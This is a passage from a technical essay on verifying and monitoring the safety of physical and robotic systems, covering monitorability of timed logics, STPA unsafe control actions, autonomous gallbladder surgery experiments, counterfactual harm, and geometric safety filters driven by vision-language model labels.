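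A runtime check can never confirm or refute the rule "after every stop command, the brake eventually engages", however long the log becomes. Suppose the log shows 10,000 stop commands and the brake engaged each time. The check can't declare the rule true, because the brake may never engage after the next command. If the brake hasn't yet engaged after the latest command, the check can't declare the rule false, because the brake could still engage later. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of the same form, in which a grant must follow every request. Once the rule has a deadline, a monitor can detect every violation.

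A property can be monitorable in this sense even if a monitor misses some of its violations. One example is "the tool never exceeds 250 mm/s, and the arm keeps returning to its home position". This property is monitorable because the tool could always exceed the limit later, which would produce the verdict false. But if the tool stays within the limit and the arm never goes home again, the monitor never reports anything. Amara and colleagues use a stricter definition that excludes such cases. They call a property monitorable only if some monitor detects all of its violations or all of the traces that satisfy it.

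They also show which rules in timed logics meet this standard. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for describing sequences of events with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and timed logics add time limits to these operators. If a rule must always hold and each "eventually" inside it has a deadline, a monitor can detect every violation, however deeply other timed rules are nested within it.

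### What happens between two readings

Traces consist of separate steps, but speed and position change continuously, and a monitor measures them only at intervals. Basin and colleagues justify using separate time steps partly because no real clock is infinitely precise. A monitor that checks a physical limit has to rely on the device model for the values between readings.

Suppose a tool's speed limit is 250 mm/s, a monitor reads its speed every 10 ms, and the tool can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s². If two successive readings are both 240 mm/s, the tool could have sped up for 5 ms and then slowed down for 5 ms, reaching 240 + 25 = 265 mm/s in between. Readings below 250 mm/s therefore don't prove that the tool stayed within the limit, but readings of up to 225 mm/s do if the sensor is exact.

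The monitor needs a margin of 50 mm/s to rule out a violation before the next reading arrives, for the same reason that a drive needs a margin for its reaction time.

### A safety property that the device cannot check

The results on monitors assume that the monitor receives every event the property mentions. An operating system can report each attempt to open a file, but a physical device doesn't get a report of everything it touches.

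The earlier definition of a local property can be applied to whole traces. Let $d(\sigma)$ be the part of a trace $\sigma$ that consists of the device's commands and its own measurements. For a given device model, $P$ is local if

$$d(\sigma)=d(\tau)\;\Rightarrow\;(\sigma\in P\Leftrightarrow\tau\in P)$$

for all traces $\sigma$ and $\tau$. If two traces look the same to the device, both must satisfy the property or both must violate it. The definition of a safety property says nothing about $d$. Whether a property is a safety property and whether it is local are therefore independent questions, and all four combinations occur:

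| | Local | Not local |
|---|---|---|
| Safety property | The motors never drive the tool faster than 250 mm/s. | The blade never touches the bile duct. |
| Not a safety property | The program eventually commands the brake to close. | The drone eventually reaches the lost hiker. |

When a surgeon uses a robot to remove a gallbladder, the blade has to cut tissue near the bile duct. "The blade never touches the bile duct" is a safety property because a touch happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can undo it. Its security automaton is even simpler than the one for the guard, with a single state and no transition for the event "blade touches duct".

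But the robot may have no sensor that detects that event. Suppose the duct runs a few millimetres further to the left in one patient than in another. The same commands could produce the same joint angles and, within the precision of the sensors, the same motor torques in both patients, while the blade touches the duct in only one. The two traces have the same $d(\sigma)$, so the property isn't local and a monitor with only the robot's own data can't enforce it exactly. The monitor can only keep the blade out of a region defined in the robot's own coordinates, as with the artery of a patient who slides along the table.

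The requirement in the table that the program eventually send the brake command is the opposite case. No finite record can show that the program will never send it, so a monitor can't detect a violation. But the device can check a proof that the program reaches the brake command after finitely many steps. The proof needs no information about the surroundings, as long as the program doesn't wait for anything from outside.

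Adding a deadline can make a property a safety property, but it doesn't provide the information needed to check it. "The drone reaches the hiker within 30 minutes" is a safety property, but the drone's own data still don't show where the hiker is. Better sensors can supply missing information, but it also has to arrive in time. If a sensor recognised the duct only on contact, the monitor could report the violation but not prevent it. To prevent the contact, the monitor has to locate the duct early enough to block the motion command while the blade can still stop.

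## Why does the same command do harm in one setting and none in another?

A command that is right in one situation can be dangerous in another, in aircraft and cars as in surgery near the bile duct. Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, to look for such commands before an accident happens. The method's handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) calls commands control actions, and defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard "in a particular context and worst-case environment". A hazard is a state of the system that the designers can prevent, such as a release of radioactive material from a power plant. The wind that might then carry the material to a city is part of the environment, which they can't control.

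Analysts write each unsafe control action as a sentence with five parts. One of the handbook's examples concerns an aircraft's automatic brakes:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | The brake controller |
| Type | provides |
| Control action | the brake command |
| Context | during a normal take-off. |
| Link to a hazard | The aircraft slows down when it is too late to abandon the take-off. |

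On landing, the same command stops the aircraft before the end of the runway. Leveson and Thomas point out that if a command were unsafe in every context, engineers would never have built it in. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a computer that shifts a car into Park while the car is moving.

Sometimes the device itself has the context needed to determine whether a command is harmful. A car measures its own speed, so a local check can block a shift into Park until the car has stopped. An aircraft's record of whether it was flying a few seconds ago distinguishes a landing from a take-off.

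A device can also get the context wrong. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown by redirecting the engines' thrust forwards. They are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until there is evidence that the aircraft has landed, such as weight on the wheels. In one accident in the handbook, the wheels slid over a very wet runway, so the software kept the reversers blocked and the aircraft ran off the end. In another, in Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that the weight switches didn't activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and raised the engine power, which drove the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

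### Harm from a command that nobody gave

STPA distinguishes four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

- The controller gives it.
- The controller doesn't give it.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon.

A check that examines each command as it arrives can't catch a missing command. If the brake controller sends nothing after touchdown, the aircraft can roll off the runway without breaking any limit on its commands. A shield could insert the missing command, but only if its data show that the command is needed. For the aircraft, the wheel speed and the fact that it was just flying might be enough. But if an artery starts to bleed while a surgical robot's instruments are still, the robot's joint and motor readings may not change, so a shield that relies on those readings could miss the bleeding.

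The worst-case check works best when the device can fall back on something harmless, such as standing still. It is harder to use when withholding a command can also do harm. If a brake controller cannot tell whether the aircraft is landing or taking off, braking fails the check because the aircraft might be taking off, and not braking fails because it might be landing. A robot that holds a clamp on a blood vessel can be in the same position, because opening the clamp might restart the bleeding and keeping it closed might starve an organ of blood.

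### Leveson's claim that safety belongs to the system

Leveson argues that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact. Engineers traditionally examine each component separately, estimate how often it fails and combine the results, for example by adding the failure rates of an encoder and a drive. According to Leveson, this works only if the components behave the same way together as they do alone.

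Her examples are accidents in which no component clearly failed. The Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. These signals were expected, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface.

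In another case, a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with a security device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ship's motion triggered the devices, because the data they used didn't distinguish a car on a ferry from a car being stolen. The cars couldn't drive off, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

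These cases show that a system can fail even when none of its components has failed, but they don't show how often this happens. Leveson and Thomas also report that STPA found more accident causes than older methods in every comparison, but they wrote the STPA handbook, so they are hardly neutral.

Leveson's claim is compatible with checks at the device. STPA turns every unsafe control action into a constraint on a controller, for example that the brake controller must not brake during a normal take-off. The device may be able to enforce that constraint, and engineers may be able to prove that it does. But they have to derive the constraint from an analysis of the whole system, and a change elsewhere in it can make the constraint wrong. The rental cars' security device may have met its specification, but the specification made no exception for ferries.

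### Two ducts and one cut

The gallbladder is a small pouch under the liver that stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the main bile duct, which runs from the liver to the intestine. Below the point where the two meet, the main duct is called the common bile duct. To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon closes the cystic duct and a nearby artery with clips and cuts through both. The common bile duct must stay intact. If the surgeon cuts it by mistake, bile leaks into the abdomen or backs up into the liver, and the patient may need major surgery to repair the damage.

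A surgical robot can close its scissors on the cystic duct or the common bile duct with the same blade path, speed and force. The common bile duct is usually wider, so the angle of the jaws might help distinguish them, but a gallstone can stretch the cystic duct, and some patients have a thin common bile duct.

The position of the blade isn't enough to tell whether a cut is safe either, because surgeons pull the gallbladder aside to see behind it, which can draw the two ducts into a single line. In the classic injury, the surgeon mistakes the common duct for the cystic duct, then clips and cuts it with good technique. A limit on force or speed would not prevent this injury, because the surgeon exceeds neither.

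Many published estimates of bile duct injuries in keyhole gallbladder removals fall between about 1 and 5 per 1,000, though they vary with the period and the definition. Surgeons in the US remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, according to the project page of *SRT-H* (2025), a surgical robot developed at Johns Hopkins University. If those rates applied to all of these operations, 700 to 3,500 patients would be injured each year.

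To avoid the mistake, surgeons use a rule called the critical view of safety, which Steven Strasberg and colleagues introduced in 1995. Before cutting either structure, the surgeon must

- clear the fat and fibrous tissue from the area between the cystic duct, the main duct and the liver;
- separate the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver;
- see two structures, and only two, entering the gallbladder.

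The two structures entering the gallbladder should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The surgeon identifies a tube by where it leads, which works because the common bile duct doesn't enter the gallbladder. If inflammation makes the critical view impossible, the surgeon can change the plan, for instance by leaving part of the gallbladder in place. All three conditions for the critical view concern the patient's tissue, so a robot can't confirm them from its joint angles and motor currents. If a robot's safety proof assumed "this tube is the cystic duct", the critical view would be the evidence for that assumption.

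### What the autonomous gallbladder experiments tested

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a robot clip and cut without a surgeon at the controls. Two neural networks controlled the robot, a da Vinci, which surgeons normally operate by hand. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the networks divide the work. Every three seconds, the high-level network processes the last five images from the endoscope (the camera inside the body) and chooses an instruction in words, either the next step, such as "grab gallbladder", or a correction, such as "move right arm to the right". The low-level network turns the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of motion. Both networks learned from roughly 16,000 short recordings of people operating the robot on 34 pig gallbladders.

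The team then tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not been trained on. It completed all 17 steps on each, although people still had to load new clips and swap tools. In a preliminary comparison, it was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon. For that comparison, the researchers altered the instruments so that they would not clip or cut.

In one video on the *SRT-H* page, the clip applier mistakenly moves to clip both tubes at once, until the high-level network corrects it to clip only one. The mistaken movement could have stayed within every limit on speed, force and position. The robot could correct the mistake because it had camera images of the tissue and had been trained to act on them.

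The experiments tested only the clipping and cutting, not the dissection that gives a surgeon the critical view. They used organs removed from pigs, which did not bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes are also too few to estimate how often rare injuries occur. A robot that failed on 30% of gallbladders would still complete eight in a row about 6% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot injures fewer than 3 patients in 1,000 would take about 1,000 operations without an injury.

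Simulation might make tests on that scale practical. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) trained a model that generates video of what would happen if the robot carried out a given movement. They call their first results with gallbladders promising, but report preliminary evidence that such a model needs to learn from failed attempts. Their gallbladder data contain only successes and recoveries, so it's unclear how well a simulator trained on such data would show the effects of cutting the wrong duct.

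By September 2026, a learned controller had removed the appendix from three of the four live rabbits it was tested on. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained it on 849 recordings of a surgeon operating on four other rabbits. The controller receives only the last 0.2 seconds of images and measurements, which is too little to infer how far the operation has progressed, so it also needs the current phase (approaching, lifting or cutting) as an input. A second network was supposed to recognise the phase from the video, but it failed with the endoscope used in the live operations, so the surgeon had to select the phase by hand.

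The robot cut with an electric current, which could flow only under five conditions:

- The controller's request exceeded a threshold.
- The request came twice in a row.
- The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed.
- The system was armed.
- The operator's interlock permitted it.

The device can check the first four from the command and its own state, but all four would still hold if the wrong tissue were between the jaws. The interlock is the only one of the five that gives someone who can see the tissue a chance to prevent the cut.

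### Harm compared with what?

Engineers can't avoid questions of anatomy by defining harm as a quantity such as force or tissue damage, because an incision damages tissue whether a surgeon or an attacker makes it. A patient agrees to the surgeon's incision because the operation as a whole should leave them better off than they would be without it.

Counterfactual accounts of harm build on this comparison. In its simplest form, the harm done by an act $a$ is

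$$H(a)=\max\bigl(0,\;U(y_b)-U(y_a)\bigr),$$

where $y_a$ is the outcome of the act, $y_b$ is what would have happened under some baseline $b$, and $U$ measures how good an outcome is for the person. Suppose a patient with gallstones would score 50 out of 100 without an operation and 90 after a normal one. Compared with no operation, the surgeon's incision does no harm. If the hospital confuses two patients and makes the same incision in a healthy person, whose score drops from 100 to 95, the harm is 5.

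No sensor can measure $y_b$, because it never happens. Someone has to predict it with a causal model of the person that covers how the disease would have developed and how the wound will heal. Even good medical data may not be enough. Suppose a trial finds that 80% of patients recover with an operation and 50% without it. The operation might save 30% of patients and harm nobody, or it might save 50% and harm the 20% who would have recovered only without it. The trial results fit both possibilities, because no patient both has the operation and goes without it.

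Whether an action counts as harm can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose the surgeon cuts the common bile duct and the patient ends up at 60 after a repair. The harm is zero if the baseline is no operation, which would have left the patient at 50, but 30 if the baseline is a normal operation, which would have left the patient at 90. Most people would say that the surgeon harmed the patient, which favours the second baseline, but the formula does not specify which baseline to use.

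*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares an act with a default action, which somebody has to choose. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of well-being instead. On this account, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative would have led to a better one. The patient at 60 has suffered harm if the default level is 80, but not if it is 50.

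The two groups also disagree about causation. Suppose one instrument cuts the duct a second before another would have cut it. The patient would have been no better off without the first cut, so the first cut did no harm under the simple formula. Beckers and colleagues use a definition that lets an analyst hold other facts fixed, such as the second instrument never making its cut, and the first cut then counts as a cause. Richens and colleagues object that this is too permissive, because an act can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. The philosopher Ben Bradley has proposed abandoning the concept of harm.

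A device has to operate before this dispute is settled, so in practice its specification uses substitutes for harm, such as force, cutting depth or a region in the robot's coordinates. Someone else has to justify the inference from the substitute to harm.

### Safety beyond the motion itself

The same problem arises outside the operating theatre when robots take instructions in everyday language and carry them out in homes or hospitals. Many of these robots use foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on broad collections of data. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (a different team from the one behind SRT-H), divide the safety of such robots into three categories:

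- Action safety means that the robot's motion respects physical constraints, such as joint limits, force limits and the avoidance of collisions.
- Decision safety means that the action is appropriate in its context. For example, a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove.
- Human-centred safety means that people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time.

A robot could put a toy on a stove slowly, gently and without a collision, and so satisfy every requirement of action safety. Kim and colleagues also give the example of handing somebody a knife, a danger that a filter for physical constraints cannot detect. A force limit would help little there, because a blade can cut with less force than such limits allow.

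The division between action safety and decision safety does not match the division between local and non-local properties. Action safety includes both joint limits, which are local, and collision avoidance, which requires information about obstacles. Kim and colleagues count "not pouring coffee too fast" under decision safety, although a limit on how fast the robot may tilt the pot would approximate it locally. Human-centred safety depends on the people involved, since a quick handover that one person expects may startle another.

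Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026) that robots need safeguards that take context into account. In *AI robots can go rogue* (2026), co-author Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle. The tilt, flow rate and trajectory are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

They think this is also why methods for making chatbots safe don't carry over to robots. A chatbot can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous whatever the circumstances. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the paper's senior author, George Pappas, wants robots to recognise "when a reasonable request becomes dangerous because of what's in the room". The paper recommends explicit rules for the AI system, safety checks at several stages between the instruction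 and the movement, and training data that include information about safety.

The rules and the training data act on the AI system itself. Kim and colleagues accept that training improves a robot's typical behaviour, but object that it puts no barrier between a wrong decision and the motors. They want separate modules that the AI system can't bypass, one to screen its plans and another to enforce physical limits on its commands. Their position paper argues for this design without testing it. A module meant to keep soft toys off hot stoves would still have to recognise the toy and find out whether the stove is hot.

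## Can the surroundings be brought into the check?

A robot that has to keep soft toys off hot stoves can measure a stove's temperature with an infrared sensor. A program can then compare the reading with a limit, just as it compares a speed. Recognising the toy is harder, because no single measurement identifies one. Engineers have four main ways to bring facts about the surroundings into a check. They differ in what they prove, what they assume and how many harmless commands they block:

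| Method | What the proof shows | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure one decisive fact | The device stops in time. | The sensor detects the fact, and quickly enough. | The device also stops for harmless things that look the same to the sensor. |
| Weaken the guarantee | The robot is at rest if a collision occurs. | Nothing nearby moves faster than a known speed. | The robot must slow down or keep its distance. |
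| Agree a contract | The full guarantee holds if the other party does its part. | The other party does its part. | The device refuses little, but the other party accepts restrictions. |
| Label the scene with AI | The tool stays out of regions drawn around the labelled objects. | The labels and outlines are correct. | Wrong labels block harmless movements. |

### A saw that detects skin

On a table saw, a circular blade sticks up through a slot, and the user pushes the wood towards it by hand. The blade's speed and the motor current hardly change if the blade cuts a thumb along with the board. The company SawStop makes saws that detect skin contact using a weak electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood barely affects the signal, but a human body conducts electricity and stores charge, so the signal changes when skin touches the blade. The electronics then release a spring that pushes an aluminium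 block into the teeth. The blade stops within about 5 milliseconds and drops below the table.

The signal makes "the blade is touching something that conducts like a body" a local property.

The saw reacts only after the blade touches the finger, so it can limit a cut but not prevent it. In 2017, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed that table saws cut no more than 3.5 mm into a probe that stands in for a finger (Federal Register, 2023). A finger moving towards the blade at 0.5 m/s travels 2.5 mm in 5 ms, while a hand that slips at 2 m/s travels 10 mm and can suffer a much deeper cut. CPSC (2025) withdrew the proposal without issuing a rule.

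Very wet wood, metal and other conductive materials can also trigger the brake. A false alarm uses up the brake cartridge and usually ruins the blade. Users can switch the detection off to cut such materials, but then the saw doesn't protect them. The sensor doesn't protect users when the blade throws a board back at them.

Other manufacturers try to detect the hand before it reaches the blade. Altendorf and Felder sell saws that do this, and such systems often use AI and "photo-proximity recognition", according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. Earlier detection leaves more time to stop the blade, but recognising a hand from a distance is harder than measuring whether something conducts electricity.

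SawStop's method works because a saw should cut wood and never flesh, and the two differ electrically. A surgeon's blade is supposed to cut flesh, so the same sensor would stop every incision.

### Distance between a robot and a person

For a robot arm, the decisive fact can be the distance to the nearest person. In speed and separation monitoring, a laser scanner or camera measures this distance, and the arm slows down or stops before the person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, the specification that also contains the force limits, gives the minimum distance. In slightly simplified notation, it is

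$$S=v_h(t_r+t_s)+v_r\,t_r+d_s+C+Z.$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, $t_r$ is the time the system needs to detect the person and react, and $t_s$ is the time the arm needs to brake. The arm approaches at speed $v_r$ and travels a distance $d_s$ while braking. $C$ is how far a body part can get past the sensor's detection zone before the sensor detects it, and $Z$ allows for errors in both measured positions.

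Engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. If the system takes 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to brake, the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m before the robot arm stops. A robot arm that moves at 1 m/s adds 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m during it, bringing the total to 0.89 m. A scanner near the floor detects a person's legs but not their outstretched arm, so engineers add at least 0.85 m for the person's reach. With another 0.1 m for measurement errors, the minimum distance is 1.84 m.

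If the robot can reach 0.8 m in every direction, it needs an empty circle with a radius of 2.64 m, or about 22 m², to work at full speed wherever it points. Slowing the arm to 0.25 m/s lets it brake in 0.075 s and cuts the part of the distance that depends on speed from 0.89 m to 0.31 m.

A scanner of this kind doesn't distinguish a person from a trolley, so the arm stops for both. The check uses a measured position for the object and a worst-case assumption about what it is. A person can still walk into the arm after it has stopped.

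### A promise the robot can keep

In 2007, the roboticist Thierry Fraichard proposed three criteria for motion safety. To decide whether a movement is safe, a robot has to take into account

- its own dynamics, such as its braking distance;
- how the objects around it will move;
- an unlimited period of time.

The third criterion excludes robots that look only a fixed time ahead. Suppose a robot travels at 4 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 4 m to stop. If a wall is 5 m away and the robot looks one second ahead, it finds no collision. A second later, the wall is 1 m away and no command can prevent the crash.

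The second criterion is the difficult one because nobody can predict how pedestrians will move for an unlimited time. Somebody could chase the robot into a corner and run into it. Proving that no collision ever happens would therefore require strong assumptions about other people's behaviour.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved weaker guarantees instead. Passive safety means that the robot is at rest whenever a collision occurs. With $v$ for the robot's speed and $p_r$ and $p_o$ for the positions of robot and obstacle, the requirement is

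$$v\ne0\;\Rightarrow\;\lVert p_r-p_o\rVert>0.$$

The robot now has to look ahead only until it has stopped. It also needs just one premise about the obstacles, which is that none of them moves faster than a known speed $V$. The robot may choose a new path only if its distance from every obstacle is greater than

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}+\frac{Vv}{b}+\left(\frac Ab+1\right)\left(\frac A2\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon(v+V)\right),$$

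where $b$ is its braking deceleration, $A$ its maximum acceleration and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far an obstacle can move while the robot brakes. The last term covers the time until the next decision, including the extra braking needed if the robot speeds up in the meantime.

With the values from the arm example and no acceleration, the three terms are 0.15, 0.48 and 0.26 m, which add up to 0.89 m. Speed and separation monitoring gives the same distance before the allowances for reach and measurement errors are added, so in effect it provides passive safety. If the robot may also accelerate at 1 m/s², the distance rises to 0.97 m.

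As with the invariant sets for keep-out zones, the proof shows that the robot can always brake to a stop before any obstacle reaches it. The obstacle in the model can be anywhere, so the result applies to all obstacles at once. The theorem prover KeYmaera checked the proof using symbols instead of numbers for braking power and reaction time, so it holds for any values of either.

To simplify the algebra, Mitsch and colleagues measure distance along two axes and use the larger value. An obstacle 0.85 m ahead and 0.85 m to the side is 1.2 m away but counts as 0.85 m away. A robot that must keep 0.89 m away therefore rejects some safe movements.

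A robot that never moves is passively safe, so the team also proved that their robots can still reach waypoints and pass intersections.

Passive safety has a more serious weakness. A warehouse robot can drive out in front of a forklift truck, stop and let the truck hit it, without breaking the rule. A stronger version, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to leave other vehicles room to stop. If a vehicle travels at up to $V$, brakes at $b_o$ and takes a time $\tau$ to react, it needs

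$$\frac{V^2}{2b_o}+\tau V.$$

A forklift moving at 3 m/s that brakes at 1.5 m/s² after a reaction time of 1 s travels 3 + 3 = 6 m before it stops. The stronger guarantee needs two more premises, the forklift's braking rate and its driver's reaction time.

Mitsch and colleagues also define passive orientation safety for robots that can't see all around them. Such a robot isn't responsible when something it couldn't see hits it from behind, as long as the robot stays within the area it has observed.

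None of these guarantees is about injury, since somebody can still walk into a knife that a stopped arm is holding.

### Contracts with the surroundings

Passive safety already depends on an assumption about other people's speed. An assume–guarantee contract makes such a dependence explicit. It consists of an assumption $A$ about the surroundings and a guarantee $G$ about the device. The device's designers prove

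$$A\Rightarrow G,$$

and somebody else is responsible for making $A$ true. For a robot behind a fence, $A$ might be that nobody is inside while the power is on. The factory's operator then has to maintain the fence and the lock on its gate, and most of the cost falls on the people who have to stay outside.

When the other party is a machine, a local check can sometimes fulfil the contract. Suppose two mobile robots share a warehouse, and each is passively safe as long as the other stays below 1.6 m/s. Each robot can enforce this speed limit on itself, which satisfies the assumption in the other's safety proof.

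The two robots then never collide. Passive safety would require both to be at rest at the moment of a collision, and two robots that start apart can't run into each other without moving. Mitsch and colleagues note that no collisions occur if every moving robot and obstacle is passively safe.

Nothing limits how fast a person can approach the arm. Suppose somebody runs towards it at 4 m/s, and the system reacts when the distance is exactly 0.89 m. They collide about 0.18 s later, while the arm is still moving at 0.73 m/s. The proof that $A$ implies $G$ is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this collision because the runner violates $A$.

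The spring model behind the force limits gives an estimate of what was lost. For an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg that hits the runner's chest, the model gives a force of about 2,100 N. If the arm had stopped in time and could recoil, the force would still have been about 1,800 N, because most of the impact comes from the runner's own speed. Both are far above the limit of 280 N, so in this case the broken assumption makes the injury only slightly worse, and keeping the guarantee wouldn't have prevented it.

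Engineers can prepare for a broken assumption by adding a guarantee that doesn't depend on it, such as the arm's speed limit, which holds whether or not somebody is running. They can also monitor the assumption with a scanner that measures people's speed. Against a runner at 4 m/s, the arm needs 1.6 + 0.25 = 1.85 m to stop in time, so the scanner can trigger the stop early enough if it detects the runner at 2 m, but not if the runner comes out from behind a pillar 1 m away.

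### Labels from a language model

A robot's scanner can show that an object is 40 cm away, but not that it is a laptop that water would ruin. Vision-language models, which are neural networks that process images and text together, can name such objects. Engineers have started to pass these names to a filter that works with geometry.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter for rules that people regard as common sense, such as not carrying a cup of water over a laptop. It works in four steps:

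1. A program combines 50 to 200 camera images with depth measurements into a three-dimensional map and labels each object in it.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the name of the object in the gripper and the names of the objects in the scene. It answers which relative positions are dangerous, where the arm should be careful and whether it may tilt what it holds.
3. The program turns the answers into shapes. For "not above the laptop", it extends the laptop's outline upwards beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth surface around the result.
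4. A control barrier function keeps the gripper out of this region. Near objects that call for care, the arm may approach the boundary at only a quarter of the usual rate.

If the arm holds a dry sponge, the region above the laptop remains open.

In the tests, people steered a real arm by remote control. In a scene with books and a cup of water, the arm broke a rule 70% of the time without a filter and 65% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the semantic filter, it broke no rules in any scene. Brunke and colleagues counted violations of the rules that their own system had generated, so the result shows that the geometric part enforces the rules it receives, but not that those rules are right.

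A separate test compared the language model's rules with more than 50 that the team had defined as correct. When prompted about each pair of objects separately, the model found 99% of the correct rules, but only 60% of the rules it produced were correct. The rest would have restricted the arm unnecessarily. When prompted for all the rules at once, the model found only 78% of the correct rules, and 29% of the rules it produced were correct. The team adjusted the final prompt until the results were accurate enough on their validation data, so the model may do worse in an unfamiliar kitchen.

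The guarantee has gaps even when the labels are right. The rule against tilting a cup is a penalty that the filter weighs against other goals, so the barrier function doesn't enforce it. The experiments also used scenes in which nothing moved except the robot and what it carried.

### When a valid theorem meets a wrong outline

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar layer to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. A vision-language model identifies the one obstacle in the scene most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton". A second network finds it in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. The program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around these points and another around the gripper. A control barrier function then changes any command that would bring the two ellipsoids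 together. This last calculation takes about 0.36 ms.

The team proved that the gripper never hits the obstacle, assuming the system has identified the right obstacle and each ellipsoid completely encloses its object. They then tested the layer in 1,600 simulated runs with household objects in the way. The share of runs without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, so the arm still hit something in almost a third of the runs with the layer.

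Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions mainly to perception. The system sometimes picked the wrong obstacle or misjudged its position. At other times the ellipsoid was too small, because the program discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre to remove stray measurements. If the discarded points include a corner of the carton, the ellipsoid may not enclose the whole carton, which would make the theorem's premise false. The theorem also doesn't cover the parts of the arm behind the gripper, which caused some of the collisions.

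The layer's collision avoidance varies widely between scenes. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) breaks down the results for eight scenes from one group of tasks, with the arm moving but not rotating its gripper. The layer avoided collisions in 32% of runs in the worst scene and 100% in the best two. The averages match those of Hu and colleagues, so the figures are probably not from an independent test. The method that English and colleagues propose instead did better on average, at 84%, but reached only 46% in its worst scene.

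The layer raised the average task success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked over objects that then hid its target, but on long tasks the rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the layer can push the arm into positions that are rare in the training data, where the model behaves erratically and doesn't recover.

### Labels that go out of date

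A correct label can also become wrong while the robot is using it. If a model needs 0.5 s to process an image, a person who walks at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m before the answer arrives. The filter may still be using the label "box" after somebody has reached in front of the box.

A filter can allow for this by widening its margin as the label ages. Let $p$ be the filter's estimate of the probability that the object is a person, $p_1$ its value just after a label and $p_0$ a cautious value for when the filter has no recent information. With age $\tau$ and a time constant $T$, the estimate moves from one to the other:

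$$p(\tau)=p_0+(p_1-p_0)\,e^{-\tau/T}.$$

Suppose the filter keeps a margin of $p$ × 50 cm, with $p_1$ = 0.1 after the label "box", $p_0$ = 0.6 and $T$ = 1 s. The margin is 5 cm for a fresh label, 21 cm after one second and 29 cm after three. If the filter treated every object as a person, the margin would always be 50 cm, and the arm might never get past a box in a narrow workspace. With a filter that used only the latest label, the margin would stay at 5 cm until the next label arrived.

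A label's age has to start when the camera takes the picture. If it starts when the answer arrives, every label appears 0.5 s fresher than it is and the margin is too small. The method also doesn't protect against a label that was wrong from the start. If the model mistakes a sleeve for a box, the margin is smallest just after the mistake. To prove that the arm keeps its distance from people, an engineer would have to assume that $p$ never falls below some minimum while a person is there.

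### Where the uncertainty ends up

Industrial standards require deterministic behaviour, while AI perception is probabilistic, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*. They use a language model to turn written safety regulations into executable tests, which they run on redundant computers of different types. This redundancy helps if a computer fails, but not if all the computers receive the same wrong label.

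In the collisions that Hu and colleagues blame on perception, the theorem was valid but one of its premises was false. The same is true when a robot arm hits someone running after a proof that assumed people walk. Each of the four methods lets a device prove more than it could from its own data, but the proof is only as reliable as the sensor, speed limit, other party or label it depends on.

Small labeling errors add up quickly. Suppose a kitchen needs 20 common-sense rules and a language model finds each with 99% probability, the rate Brunke and colleagues measured. If the errors are independent, the model has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of missing at least one rule. A more rigorous proof of the geometric filter would not change that chance.

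## Can a device tell what a command is for?

Correctly labelling every object around a drone would not show why somebody sent it. Suppose a woman orders a kitchen knife for her brother, and a drone delivers it to his house. She might be sending it because he likes to cook, or because he has told her that he wants to stab his neighbour and she wants to help him. In either case, the drone flies the same route at the same speed and lowers the same parcel onto the same doorstep.

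### Why better sensors don't help

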